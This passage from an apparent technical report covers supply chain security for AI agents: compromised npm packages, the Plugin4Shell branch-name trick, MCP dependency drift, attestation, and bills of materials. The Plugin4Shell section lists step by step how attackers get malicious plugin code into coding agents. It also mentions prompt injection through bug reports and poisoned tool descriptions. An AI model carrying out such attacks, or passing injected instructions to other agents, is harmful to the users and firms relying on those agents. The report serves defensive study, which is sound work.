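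GitHub projects can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because the projects must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

### Honest builds of malicious source

An attacker who can change the source does not need to interfere with the build. On 9 September 2026, someone took over the maintainer account of dforge-mcp, an npm package containing an MCP server. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the case, drawing on a report by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. GitHub built the malicious source, and the attestation records the attacker's commit.

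The first malicious version, 0.2.20, would not install. The next, 0.2.21, worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. Its malware gave the attacker remote control of the machine, but only once the MCP server was launched, so blocking npm's install scripts, a common precaution, would not have helped. An agent configured to fetch the latest version each time it starts a server would have downloaded and launched the malware in one step.

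CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organisation. When it published its report on 20 September, eleven days after the attack, it had also found no advisory in OSV, in GitHub's database or from the maintainer. Until then, a scanner that compared a bill of materials with those databases would have found nothing wrong with version 0.2.21. TanStack, by contrast, published an advisory on the evening of its own compromise and obtained a CVE. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)* shows that the United States government also added the TanStack attack to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, with a deadline of 10 June for action. A small MCP server may run with as much access as a well-known library, but far fewer people are likely to be watching it.

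In May, StepSecurity called validly attested malware "extremely rare". At least three other cases came between TanStack and dforge-mcp:

- On 1 June, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from temporary branches. According to Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, this worked because trusted publishing accepted a workflow with the right filename on any branch.
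- In July, attackers published poisoned packages through the release workflows of AsyncAPI, a project for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) traces the attack to a stolen token belonging to a privileged bot.
- In August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.

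Filling in one trusted publishing field could have stopped some of these attacks. Many maintainers leave it blank, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, which estimates that filling it in takes about five minutes per package. This would help against releases from temporary branches, but not against malicious code on the main branch.

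### A repository name that changes hands

A flaw in trusted publishing itself became public in October 2026. npm identified an authorised repository by its name. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could often register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename and publish new versions of the package. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check that number.

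Help Net Security reports that researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. The researchers tested the full attack on a package of their own. Nobody knows whether an attacker used it. A package published this way would have had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. Comparing that name with the project's current address would reveal a renamed or moved repository. It would reveal less if the project had deleted the repository, because the attacker's copy would have the name users remembered.

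Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says it heard nothing after 8 July, despite sending six more messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced a fix that ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity when a package is first released successfully. GitHub's statement does not make clear whether this also protects settings that maintainers had used before the change. Bloom has not published the names of the exposed packages, which keeps a list of targets from attackers but also prevents users from checking it for their own dependencies.

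### Did provenance fail?

A post on Adventures in Nodeland, written after an earlier attack on the npm package Axios, calls trusted publishing "a risky illusion" because it checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to. Rohan Prabhu, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026), makes the narrower point that provenance "does not protect against a compromised push credential."

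Prabhu is right, and dforge-mcp is a clear example, but the broader criticism leaves out the attacks that provenance can stop. An attacker who registers an impostor package, or who uploads a package from a laptop with a stolen npm token, cannot get an attestation that names the real project's repository. An installer that requires an attestation naming that repository would reject both packages. Incident reports mostly describe attacks that succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how many attacks provenance prevents.

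Provenance can also speed up an investigation. The dforge-mcp attestation is still in Sigstore's log, although the package has been withdrawn, and it points to the attacker's commit. In the Red Hat case, the log preserves the name of the temporary branch. The benefit was smaller for TanStack, where the attestations pointed to legitimate source code. TanStack credits outside researchers, who worked from the malicious packages themselves, with finding the attack.

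Trusted publishing has a drawback. Under the older system, someone who could change a project's source still needed an npm token to publish, although many projects stored that token in their build service anyway. CloudSEK concludes that with trusted publishing, the ability to push code to dforge-mcp was enough to publish it. TanStack similarly complains that once a maintainer has authorised a workflow, any code that runs in it can obtain a publishing credential, and nobody reviews the individual release. TanStack is considering a return to short-lived tokens with manual review, or a check that detects uploads from an unexpected step of the workflow.

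So the attestations worked as designed. Treating a valid attestation as approval of the code is a mistake, and npm's tools make it an easy one, since the dforge-mcp release would have passed npm's own signature check.

### What would have kept the malicious versions from users

Security failed at different points in the two best-documented cases, so they call for different remedies. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each measure would have worked.

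| Measure | TanStack | dforge-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated builds (SLSA Build L3) | Yes | No |
| Second person reviews source changes | No | Probably |
| Second person approves the finished package | Probably | Probably |
| Independent rebuild from the same source | Yes, if the build is reproducible | No |
| One-day wait before new versions install | Yes | Yes |

Source review would have mattered most for dforge-mcp, where the attacker could push directly to the main branch. Under SLSA's Source Track, a user's software can require a signed record that the project had review rules and followed them. TanStack's packages would have passed this check because the source changes were harmless. An independent rebuild checks the build process instead. A second party builds the package from the same source on separate machines, and a difference between the two results reveals interference with the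 original build. If the source is malicious, both builds will contain the malware.

Release approval should come after the build, when a reviewer at npm would have seen 84 TanStack versions, all from runs that had failed their tests, instead of the two harmless fixes visible beforehand. SLSA suggests an automatic alert for any upload from a failed run, which could have shortened the exposure by hours. But the attacker broke the tests by accident, and TanStack acknowledges that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for longer. Approval also requires a second person, and many small projects have only one maintainer.

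A waiting period is the only measure in the table that users can adopt without help from the publisher. Their installer ignores versions less than, say, a day old. Researchers had publicly reported the TanStack attack within half an hour, and the malicious dforge-mcp release was the latest version for barely longer. Like pinning, a waiting period delays urgent security fixes. Users could make an exception for them, but an attacker could then present a malicious release as an urgent fix. The wait also helps only if somebody examines new versions in the meantime, and malware that stays inactive for a week might still be undetected when the wait ends.

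People can't realistically check every attestation by hand, particularly when agents install the packages. Bloom estimates from its own monitoring data that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing the package or its maintainer. SLSA proposes that a trusted verifier check the attestations and publish one signed summary, which other people's software can check instead.

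The web shop with two agents could apply such rules in one place by making both agents install packages through an internal copy of the registry. That copy would hold back new versions and reject any package whose attestation named the wrong repository. It would not cover the bug tracker's remote MCP server, because the shop never installs it.

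## Plugin4Shell: agents that did not verify the version they had pinned

An internal copy of npm would not cover the payments firm's plugin either, because coding agents often fetch plugins straight from a Git repository. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue file that tells the agent where to find each plugin. To stop a plugin from changing after review, the catalogue can pin it to one commit by that commit's 40-character hash. AIR, the company that made the test skill brand-landingpage, published *Plugin4Shell* on 17 September 2026. It described a way around these pins in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

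### How different code got past the pin

Git lets a project have several branches, which are named lines of work that move forward as people add commits. A branch can have almost any name, including 40 characters that look like a hash. If a name fits both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch, as Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains. An attack on Claude Code, Codex or Copilot could go like this:

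1. The attacker controls a plugin's repository and offers a harmless version. The marketplace reviews it and pins its commit.
2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is the pinned hash, puts malicious code on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the pinned hash. Git finds the branch with that name and puts the malicious files on the disk.
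4. The agent reports a successful installation at the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the same problem. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it as FETCH_HEAD, Git's temporary name for whatever it has just fetched. If the attacker had named the default branch FETCH_HEAD, Git used that branch instead.

After the checkout, none of the four agents compared the commit in the working folder with the pinned one. An agent should use Git to make this comparison and stop if the two differ, which Constantin describes as a one-line fix. The agents used the hash only as a name to look up, so they lost its main benefit, which is that anyone can check the result against it.

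AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the checkout. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit, agents that already have the plugin fetch it again without the user doing anything. The attack still works only if the attacker controls the repository and the marketplace changes the pin. A plugin's owner could probably prompt this change by submitting a harmless update for review.

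Attackers can also take over somebody else's repository. AIR says its earlier research, SkillJacking, found 925 hijacked skills affecting 134,000 agents, but its summary does not make clear whether criminals or AIR's own researchers took over the repositories. AIR also built working exploits for all four agents, which shows that the attack is practical but not that anyone has used it against real victims.

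### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and reported it to all four vendors in June. The table shows each agent's status in late September.

| Agent | Name the attacker gives the branch | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The pinned hash | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | The pinned hash | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
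| GitHub Copilot | The pinned hash | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | FETCH_HEAD | No fix planned; Google is retiring the product |

Codex users were told more about the fix than Claude Code users were. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages and found that Codex's list of changes includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". Claude Code's release notes for version 2.1.179 have nine entries, on matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, and none mentions the pin. A company that relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to prioritize this one. Digital Matters also cites a report by The Hacker News that, as of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Software that looks for known vulnerabilities by CVE would therefore not have flagged an old copy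 of Claude Code for this flaw.

GitHub replied that its platform does not allow branches or tags that imitate commit hashes, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR's researchers answered that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Both statements are correct. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* names Bitbucket as a host that allows such branches, and any self-hosted Git server can allow them too. Copilot users whose plugins all come from GitHub are therefore protected from this method by the host's restriction rather than by Copilot itself.

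This also reduces the likely number of people at risk. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" seems to include everyone who uses the four products. For three of those products, the attack works only if the user has a plugin from a host that allows the misleading branch name, which is probably true of far fewer people.

Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the flaw in Gemini CLI. It had moved consumer users to a newer product, Antigravity, in June, and it advises the remaining users to switch too. Existing installations will stay vulnerable. Help Net Security notes that Antigravity lacks the plugin pinning system that the attack exploits. An agent without pins can't have this flaw, but its users need some other assurance that a plugin won't change after review.

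### Who has to make the check

The marketplace lists a pinned plugin's hash in its catalogue, the plugin's owner keeps the code in a repository, and the agent uses the hash to fetch files onto the user's machine. The marketplace can review the right commit and publish its hash, but it cannot see which files an agent fetches. AIR therefore argues that only a change to the agent can restore the guarantee. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that block branch names resembling hashes, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support, and it would not help against the Gemini CLI variant.

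AIR's claim that no marketplace can fix the flaw is a little too broad. It holds for a catalogue that points to other people's repositories, but a marketplace could keep and serve its own copy of each reviewed plugin, much as npm does with packages. The plugin's owner would then have no branch to rename. An ordinary plugin author could not replace the copy, but someone who broke into the marketplace could, so the agent would still need to check the hash. The marketplace would also have to pay for storage and process every update itself, which is more work than maintaining a list of addresses.

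Red Hat's August 2026 advice for Claude Code plugin authors describes an even weaker system, with no code signing, no central vetting and no pinning by version or hash. This conflicts with AIR's account, in which marketplaces could pin plugins but Claude Code failed to enforce the pins. Pins may be optional, which could explain the conflict. Without a pin, a user who installs a plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment, as Red Hat describes, so an attacker would not need a trick with branch names.

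In a multi-agent system, the agent with the weakest version check can expose the others to attack. Suppose the web shop's planning agent runs on Copilot and its coding agent on an updated Codex, and both load the payments firm's plugin from a Bitbucket repository that an attacker controls. Codex would refuse the malicious version, but Copilot, if still unpatched, would install it. The compromised planning agent could then send the coding agent malicious instructions that look like ordinary tasks. A company would have to know the version of the plugin and of every agent that loads it.

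### A pinned server with 15 sets of dependencies

Checking the commit secures only the files in that commit. A plugin can contain settings that start an MCP server, and that server usually depends on packages from a public registry. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* described an administrator's workstation at Corelight, a network security company, that was set to run one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration.

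James Lagermann, who discovered the problem, found that 23 of the server's 69 packages had changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles signed login tokens, and the MCP development kit. All of this code runs with the server's access. The MCP servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

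The cause was that Corelight's agents started the server with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The configuration named an exact release, and uvx fetched it correctly. For one community server, the project also supplied a lockfile with the exact version and hash of every dependency, but uvx ignored it. Instead, uvx read the package's looser requirements and chose suitable versions from PyPI each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

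It didn't rebuild the environment at every start. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a saved copy, and the saved copies included 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. At that rate, if a hijacked dependency stays available for 35 minutes, about as long as the malicious dforge-mcp release was the latest version, the chance that a rebuild falls within that time is roughly 35 minutes out of the 2,880 in two days, or 1.2%. A company with 80 such servers, all rebuilding at different times, should expect about one of them to install the malware. If the hijacked version stays up for six hours, the chance for each server rises to 12.5%.

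Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, at each installation or whenever someone built a new container image (a packaged copy of the server with everything it needs to run). The risks differ, because a server that fetches packages only at installation changes much less often than one that does so at every launch. The sample was not random, so the two-thirds share can't be applied to MCP servers in general. Lagermann says every administrator he has spoken to was using at least one server with this weakness, but he doesn't say how many he spoke to.

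He notified the maintainers of the 23 servers or the services that distribute them. One company that runs an exchange for agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server. A warning about how people install a component can lead to changes even when its code has no flaw to patch.

### What it costs to freeze a server

Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, turned off update checks and started the installed copy directly instead of through the launcher. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages never changed. The method should produce this result, so the trial mainly confirms that nothing else on the machines was updating the packages.

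When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security. The server's maintainers had presumably not updated the lockfile for some time. Freezing the server held back any security fixes in the newer versions.

The ClawHub study showed that an old package is not necessarily dangerous. But a company has to examine its own server to learn whether an agent can reach a flaw in it, and freezing the version does not prompt the company to do that.

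Lagermann recommends following each maintainer's advice on updates. Every night he checks the servers he maintains for new vulnerabilities, and the next morning he updates any affected server and records what changed. This mostly resolves the conflict between stability and prompt repairs, because versions change only when someone has a reason to change them. It also requires daily work by a person or a service. A small company that can't manage that might do better with automatic updates after a waiting period of about a day.

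A lockfile for a skill or plugin would need to cover everything the component starts. A correct pin on the payments firm's plugin would lock the instruction for the agent to launch a server. It would lock the server's 60 or 70 packages only if the plugin also included their hashes and the launcher checked the packages against them.

### Servers that run on someone else's machine

A user of a remote MCP server has no files to pin, and Red Hat points out that the server's responses can change without a commit or review. If a pinned plugin contains the server's address, the hash covers the address but not the server's code or responses. AIR's test skill exploited the same gap with an ordinary web page.

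OX Security, which sells software supply chain protection, tried to measure how much users can find out about such servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX's report *Plug and Pray* covers 542,207 open-source components that the company analysed between July and October 2026, across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. The percentages describe different sets, and the article does not define all of those sets.

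| Finding | Share | Set that the share describes |
|---|---:|---|
| Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions | 22% | MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
| Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions | 26% | Skills, apparently only those flagged |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Skills, apparently only those flagged |
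| OX found the owner of the source | 70% | MCP servers, either all or only those flagged |
| OX found the owner of the source | 93% | npm packages, either all or only those flagged |
| Runs on machines the publisher controls | 67% | Apparently MCP servers, either all or only those flagged |
| Malicious in the first version OX observed | 82% | Not defined; plausible only for components judged malicious |

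The uncertainty matters most for the 67% figure. If it covers all MCP servers, users cannot verify the code running on most of them. If it covers only suspicious ones, it may instead reflect attackers' preference for hosting their own servers, and readers could infer little from it about the bug tracker's service in the web shop example.

The 82% makes sense as a share of malicious components, but not of all MCP servers, because that would make four out of five of them malicious. Read that way, it suggests a limit on pinning. If a component's first version is harmful, pinning keeps that version in place, and there is no clean version to compare it with. However, OX's observations began in July, so some of these components may have had earlier versions that it never saw.

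A remote server can also attack the software that connects to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a case from October 2026. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, opened a web address supplied by the server when a user signed in. On Windows, part of that address could reach PowerShell, the system's command program, and run as a command. Pillar Security reported the flaw in late August. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to defend against. It still repaired the flaw on 28 September, but without a CVE or an advisory. Pinning a local component would not have helped, since the attack came from the server and the user's own software was unchanged.

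### What remote attestation could add

The build attestations on npm describe a file that the user can download and compare. Remote attestation tries to give similar evidence about a program running on a distant machine. A protected part of the server's processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Before sending any data, the agent checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the operator has changed the program, the hashes don't match.

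Besides having the right hardware, the operator of the bug tracker's server would have to publish the expected measurement for each release, along with source code or an independent review that shows what the measured program does. Otherwise the agent would learn only that an unknown program had stayed the same. The agent would also have to tie the measurement to its own connection, so that an attacker could not show it evidence from a machine running the published release while running different software on another. Each update would produce a new measurement that someone would need to approve, which would bring back the delay that frozen servers have.

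Even if the match is perfect and the server's program isn't malicious, the program could return a bug report that contains an attacker's hidden instructions. Attestation wouldn't catch them, because the report is data and not part of the program. The program could also pass what it receives to another service that nobody has measured. Remote attestation is therefore best suited to a server that handles sensitive data with a small, stable program, and much less to one that mainly passes on text from the public.

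A simpler measure needs no special hardware. The agent could record a hash of every tool name and description when the user first approves a server, and ask for approval again if any of them change. This would detect a rug pull that rewrites a tool's description, but not one that keeps the description and changes what the tool does with the user's data.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 covers

A common plugin format could be a natural place for such requirements. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* describes an open standard that GitHub published on 6 August 2026 with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. The standard lets an author package skills and MCP servers once for all compatible agents. A plugin has a description file, plugin.json, a folder of skills and a file with MCP settings.

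GitHub's announcement lists no requirement for a publisher's signature, a hash of the contents, a lockfile for the servers' dependencies or a build attestation, though the full specification may include such requirements. The announcement shows that the backers presented the standard mainly as a way to avoid maintaining several versions of the same plugin.

The controls that GitHub does describe are Copilot settings for administrators. A company can install or block particular plugins, restrict developers to approved marketplaces, and allow individual MCP servers by address, command or name. The web shop could use these settings to exclude every marketplace except its own. But approving a remote server by address is like pinning a plugin to a repository without naming a commit, because the operator can still change what runs at that address.

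The plugin format also makes review harder. A plugin may include a folder that only one agent reads, and Copilot's folder can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. A reviewer who tests the plugin in another agent would not see those hooks run. Reviewers would have to check every folder or specify which agents their approval covers.

A shared standard could also help address the original flaw. Four companies made the same mistake in separate products, and three of the four products belong to backers of Agent Plugins. A compatibility test could give each agent a repository with a branch named after the pinned hash, and fail any agent that installs the wrong code. The test would take little effort to run, and it would have caught the flaw in Copilot without waiting for GitHub and AIR to agree on how serious it was.

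## Bills of materials for AI systems and United States procurement rules

Plugin4Shell had no CVE when AIR published it, so the web shop could have checked its exposure only from its own record of which plugin versions each agent loads. A bill of materials should supply that record. Software bills of materials (SBOMs) have standard formats and official guidance, but researchers and governments are still working out what a bill of materials for agents should contain.

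### What the list contains

The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 29 July 2026 with 17 other agencies, most of them foreign. Eight of its 17 data fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers (standard strings that a scanner can look up in a vulnerability database), hash, the method that produced the hash, and its relationship to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it and with which tool.

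The relationships turn the list into a graph. If a file server includes a web library that includes a parser, the bill should record both links. The 2021 version of the guidance covered only the top level of dependencies, while the new one covers the whole chain. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component isn't listed.

That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the tool that made the list. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* cites a 2023 study that ran six SBOM generators on 26 Java projects and found that they could list different dependencies for the same project. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, cites an older review of 50 open-source SBOMs, in which two fifths lacked version information and none met the 2021 minimum.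 CISA believes the tools have improved a lot since then, but notes that a signature on an SBOM does not confirm that the list is complete.

Under the guidance, an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. An agent skill's SKILL.md file is not code, so a supplier could meet the minimum without listing the file in which Liu and colleagues found most malicious skill behaviour.

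### Extending the list to models and datasets

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, and both can now describe AI components. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with a model card for the architecture, training data and test results. It can also list outside services, which suits a remote MCP server better than a package entry. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI systems and datasets, and can record that a model was "trained on" or "tested on" a particular dataset.

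The formats offer fields but don't specify which ones a supplier should fill in. On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed a voluntary list of 50 elements to include, divided into seven groups. Thirteen elements describe each model, including its hash, its licence and any model it was fine-tuned from. Ten describe each dataset, including where the data came from, how people labelled it and whether it contains personal information. The other five groups cover the document, the whole system, its infrastructure, its security and its performance.

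This list covers agents only marginally. The data flow element can describe the protocols agents use to communicate, and another element covers the tools the system uses. None of the 50 elements is specifically for a prompt, a skill or the permissions of a single tool. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help a company estimate the damage from a compromise, but left it out, noting that different jurisdictions might treat autonomy differently.

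### Signed weights and unrecorded training

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in one or more files. To sign them, a publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, offers a tool that does this through Sigstore, the signing service that npm uses. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and compare the results with the manifest.

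A signature check protects against altered copies. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) describes compromised models that appeared safe but contained code to steal data or open a backdoor. The check would catch such a model only if an attacker had tampered with a known publisher's files. The web shop can't make the check because it rents its model and never receives the weights. For such cases, the G7 group tells whoever writes the bill of materials to mark the hash as unknown.

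A signature also doesn't show how the publisher made the model. Training is harder to record than the build of an npm package. Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google, explains that training often involves improvised steps that aren't recorded in any central configuration, and that version control is less mature for datasets than for code. Developers also have to decide whether to record the names of datasets or individual data items. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large model as a check, and nobody can tell from reading the weights how the data affected them.

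For confidential data, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes binding a model's record to its datasets through cryptographic references, without including the data. An auditor with access to a dataset could then confirm that it is the one listed. But a dataset's hash does not prove that the model was trained on it. To prove this, the training system would have to sign a statement linking the dataset hashes to the hash of the finished weights, much as GitHub's build service does for a package. The statement would still not show whether the data was poisoned.

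### Notices that a flaw does not matter

A company can use an SBOM to find out that it has a flawed component, but not whether the flaw is exploitable in the product. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice provides that information in machine-readable form. Its issuer gives each known flaw one of four statuses for a particular product: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" notice normally includes a reason, for example that the vulnerable code never runs.

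The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for full advisories, including affected versions and remedies, and VEX is one of its profiles. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) notes that CSAF 2.0 is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153:2025, and repeats an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components are not exploitable in the product. The ClawHub study found a similar gap between the number of alerts and the number of flaws that an agent could reach.

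A maintainer can judge a component on its own more easily than a system built from several. Suppose the maintainer of the shop's file server announces that a flaw in its parser is harmless because the server only opens files that its owner wrote. But the shop's coding agent may save text from a stranger's bug report and then have the server open it. The company that combined the components knows this, so it is in the best position to issue the VEX notice, though a small company may have nobody who can do the analysis. VEX also depends on the flaw having an identifier, so it would have been of little use for Plugin4Shell in September.

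### A bill of materials for the web shop

Several proposals from 2026 would add information about agents to bills of materials. *AgentFlow* calls for links that show which agents can use which tools, and which resources those tools can reach. *MCP Pitfall Lab* would include the names, descriptions and parameters of a server's tools, because they influence how an agent plans. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* would require a hash of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), taken when the agent loads it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes a list of skills and their declared permissions that is compatible with CycloneDX, so that existing vulnerability software can read it.

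A short bill for the shop could combine these ideas. The versions and hashes below are invented.

| Entry | Version | Hash | Used by | May do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 4.2 | `c81d…` | Employee | Send tasks to the coding agent |
| Coding agent | 2.8 | `09fa…` | Planning agent | Run tests; send reports to the planning agent |
| Language model | Release of 1 July 2026 | Unknown (rented) | Both agents | Nothing directly |
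| Planning prompt | 12 | `51c0…` | Planning agent | Nothing directly |
| Coding prompt | 31 | `e4b7…` | Coding agent | Nothing directly |
| Database skill | 1.3 | `2d96…` (whole folder) | Coding agent | Change the test database |
| Payments plugin | Commit `7be2…` | `a05e…` | Both agents | Read test payments |
| File server (local MCP) | 0.9.4 | `f318…` | Coding agent | Read and write the source folder |
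| example-parser (package) | 3.1.0 | `88ac…` | File server | Same as the file server |
| Bug tracker (remote MCP) | Unknown | `6c2f…` (tool descriptions only) | Planning agent | Read bug reports |

Now suppose an advisory announces that every version of example-parser before 3.1.2 lets an attacker run code by means of a crafted file. The shop's security software could proceed as follows:

1. It searches for example-parser in any version before 3.1.2 and finds version 3.1.0.
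2. It follows the "used by" column from the parser to the file server, and from there to the coding agent.
3. It looks up what the file server may do. An attacker who controlled it could change the shop's source code.
4. It checks who receives messages from the coding agent, and finds the planning agent.

Let *D(v)* be the set of agents that use the flawed component *v*, directly or through other components. Let *M(v)* be the set of other agents that can receive messages from a member of *D(v)*, directly or through further agents. In this case, *D(v)* contains the coding agent and *M(v)* contains the planning agent. The shop should repair the file server first, then check the reports the planning agent received for signs of manipulation. A bill of materials for the file server alone would show only the first link, from the parser to the server.

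Searching a bill of materials is simple once it exists, but the benefit of the extra fields is largely untested. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) compares its own format with three earlier ones on 16 capabilities, including tool permissions, approval steps and the reach of credentials. Its format scores 14, an ordinary SBOM scores 1, and the two AI formats score 1.5 and 2. The format's developers chose the 16 capabilities, so a high score was likely, but the comparison does show that the older formats lack proper fields for permissions and approvals. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* specifies an agent bill, but no software yet produces it.

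A list this detailed would also show an attacker which component leads to the source code, so the shop would want to limit who can see it. The CISA guidance allows this.

### What actually ran

The bill of materials describes the agents as the shop set them up, but their components may have changed by the time an agent runs. The dependencies of Corelight's pinned MCP server changed repeatedly, so a list made on the first day would soon have been wrong. A list of installed components also doesn't show which of them an agent used for a particular task.

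*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate bill of materials for each run. It would record which skills the software made visible to the agent, which it excluded and which the agent activated, with the version and source of each. If the database skill later proved malicious, the shop could find the runs that had activated it and replace the credentials those runs could reach. With only an inventory, the shop would have to treat every run since the installation as suspect.

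Radanliev, Maple and colleagues go further by connecting the bill to vulnerability notices. One module of their system records the starting environment, another watches for dependencies that change during a run, and a third issues VEX statements based on what happened in the run. They call these modules agents, although the modules follow fixed policies and do not learn. They report that the system captured dependencies more fully than ReproZip, SciUnit and ProvStore. Those are tools for reproducing scientific computations, and the test used data-analysis workloads, so the result offers little evidence about agents that choose their own tools.

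The related system by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, published in May 2026, has a more relevant test. For a component *c* and a vulnerability *v*, its basic rule is:

*Affected(c, v) = 1 if Match(c, v) = 1 and every condition in P(v) appears in the runtime record; otherwise 0.*

*Match* means that a database lists the component as having the vulnerability. *P(v)* is the set of conditions that an attack requires, such as network access or a certain privilege level. If the parser's flaw requires a network connection and the record shows none, the system reports "not affected".

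The test covered about 10,000 component entries, 62% from real container images and public SBOM collections and the rest synthetic. A trained classifier that used both the bill of materials and the runtime record reached an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.78 for only matching components against a database. Runtime information changed the verdict for 31% of AI-specific items, such as models, prompts and tools. One common reason was that the system never sent anything to the prompt in question.

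These scores measure agreement with the framework's own rule, because there were no outside labels showing what an attacker could exploit. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as evidence of feasibility. Twelve specialists reviewed 250 of the advisories, which is a partial outside check, though some of the specialists came from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the researchers work.

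The rule has a more serious problem when records are missing. In trials that deleted 10% to 30% of the runtime events, it tended towards "not affected". This is dangerous for defenders because a broken monitor would make vulnerable components look safe, though Radanliev and colleagues describe it as a reliable safety floor. Even a complete record covers only past behaviour, and a server that has never made an outside connection may still be able to make one when an attacker asks. The rule would be safer if "not affected" required proof that a sandbox blocks the connection, and if any gap in the record led to "under investigation".

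### Which session produced a change

Suppose the shop learns in October that its bug tracker was compromised for a week in September. The bill shows that the planning agent uses the tracker. The shop also needs to know which code changes came from tasks the planning agent wrote that week, but neither the bill nor the commit history contains this information. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for each change to fill this gap. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry the proposal requires.

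Under this design, software outside the agent's control logs each session (one run or conversation of an agent). The log includes the prompts, the replies, the tool calls with their results, the model the agent requested, and the model that answered. When the code is committed, the software signs a statement that names the commit, lists the hash of every session log that contributed to it, and identifies an accountable owner and any human reviewers. Before the company publishes the change, a gate checks the signature and the logs against company policy, and blocks the change if the statement is missing.

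To investigate the bug tracker, the shop would search the logs for sessions that used it, then find the statements that cite those sessions and the commits listed in those statements. A session can also record which session started it, so the shop could follow the link from the planning agent's session to the coding agent's. This would extend the shop's bill of materials to cover individual pieces of work as well as components.

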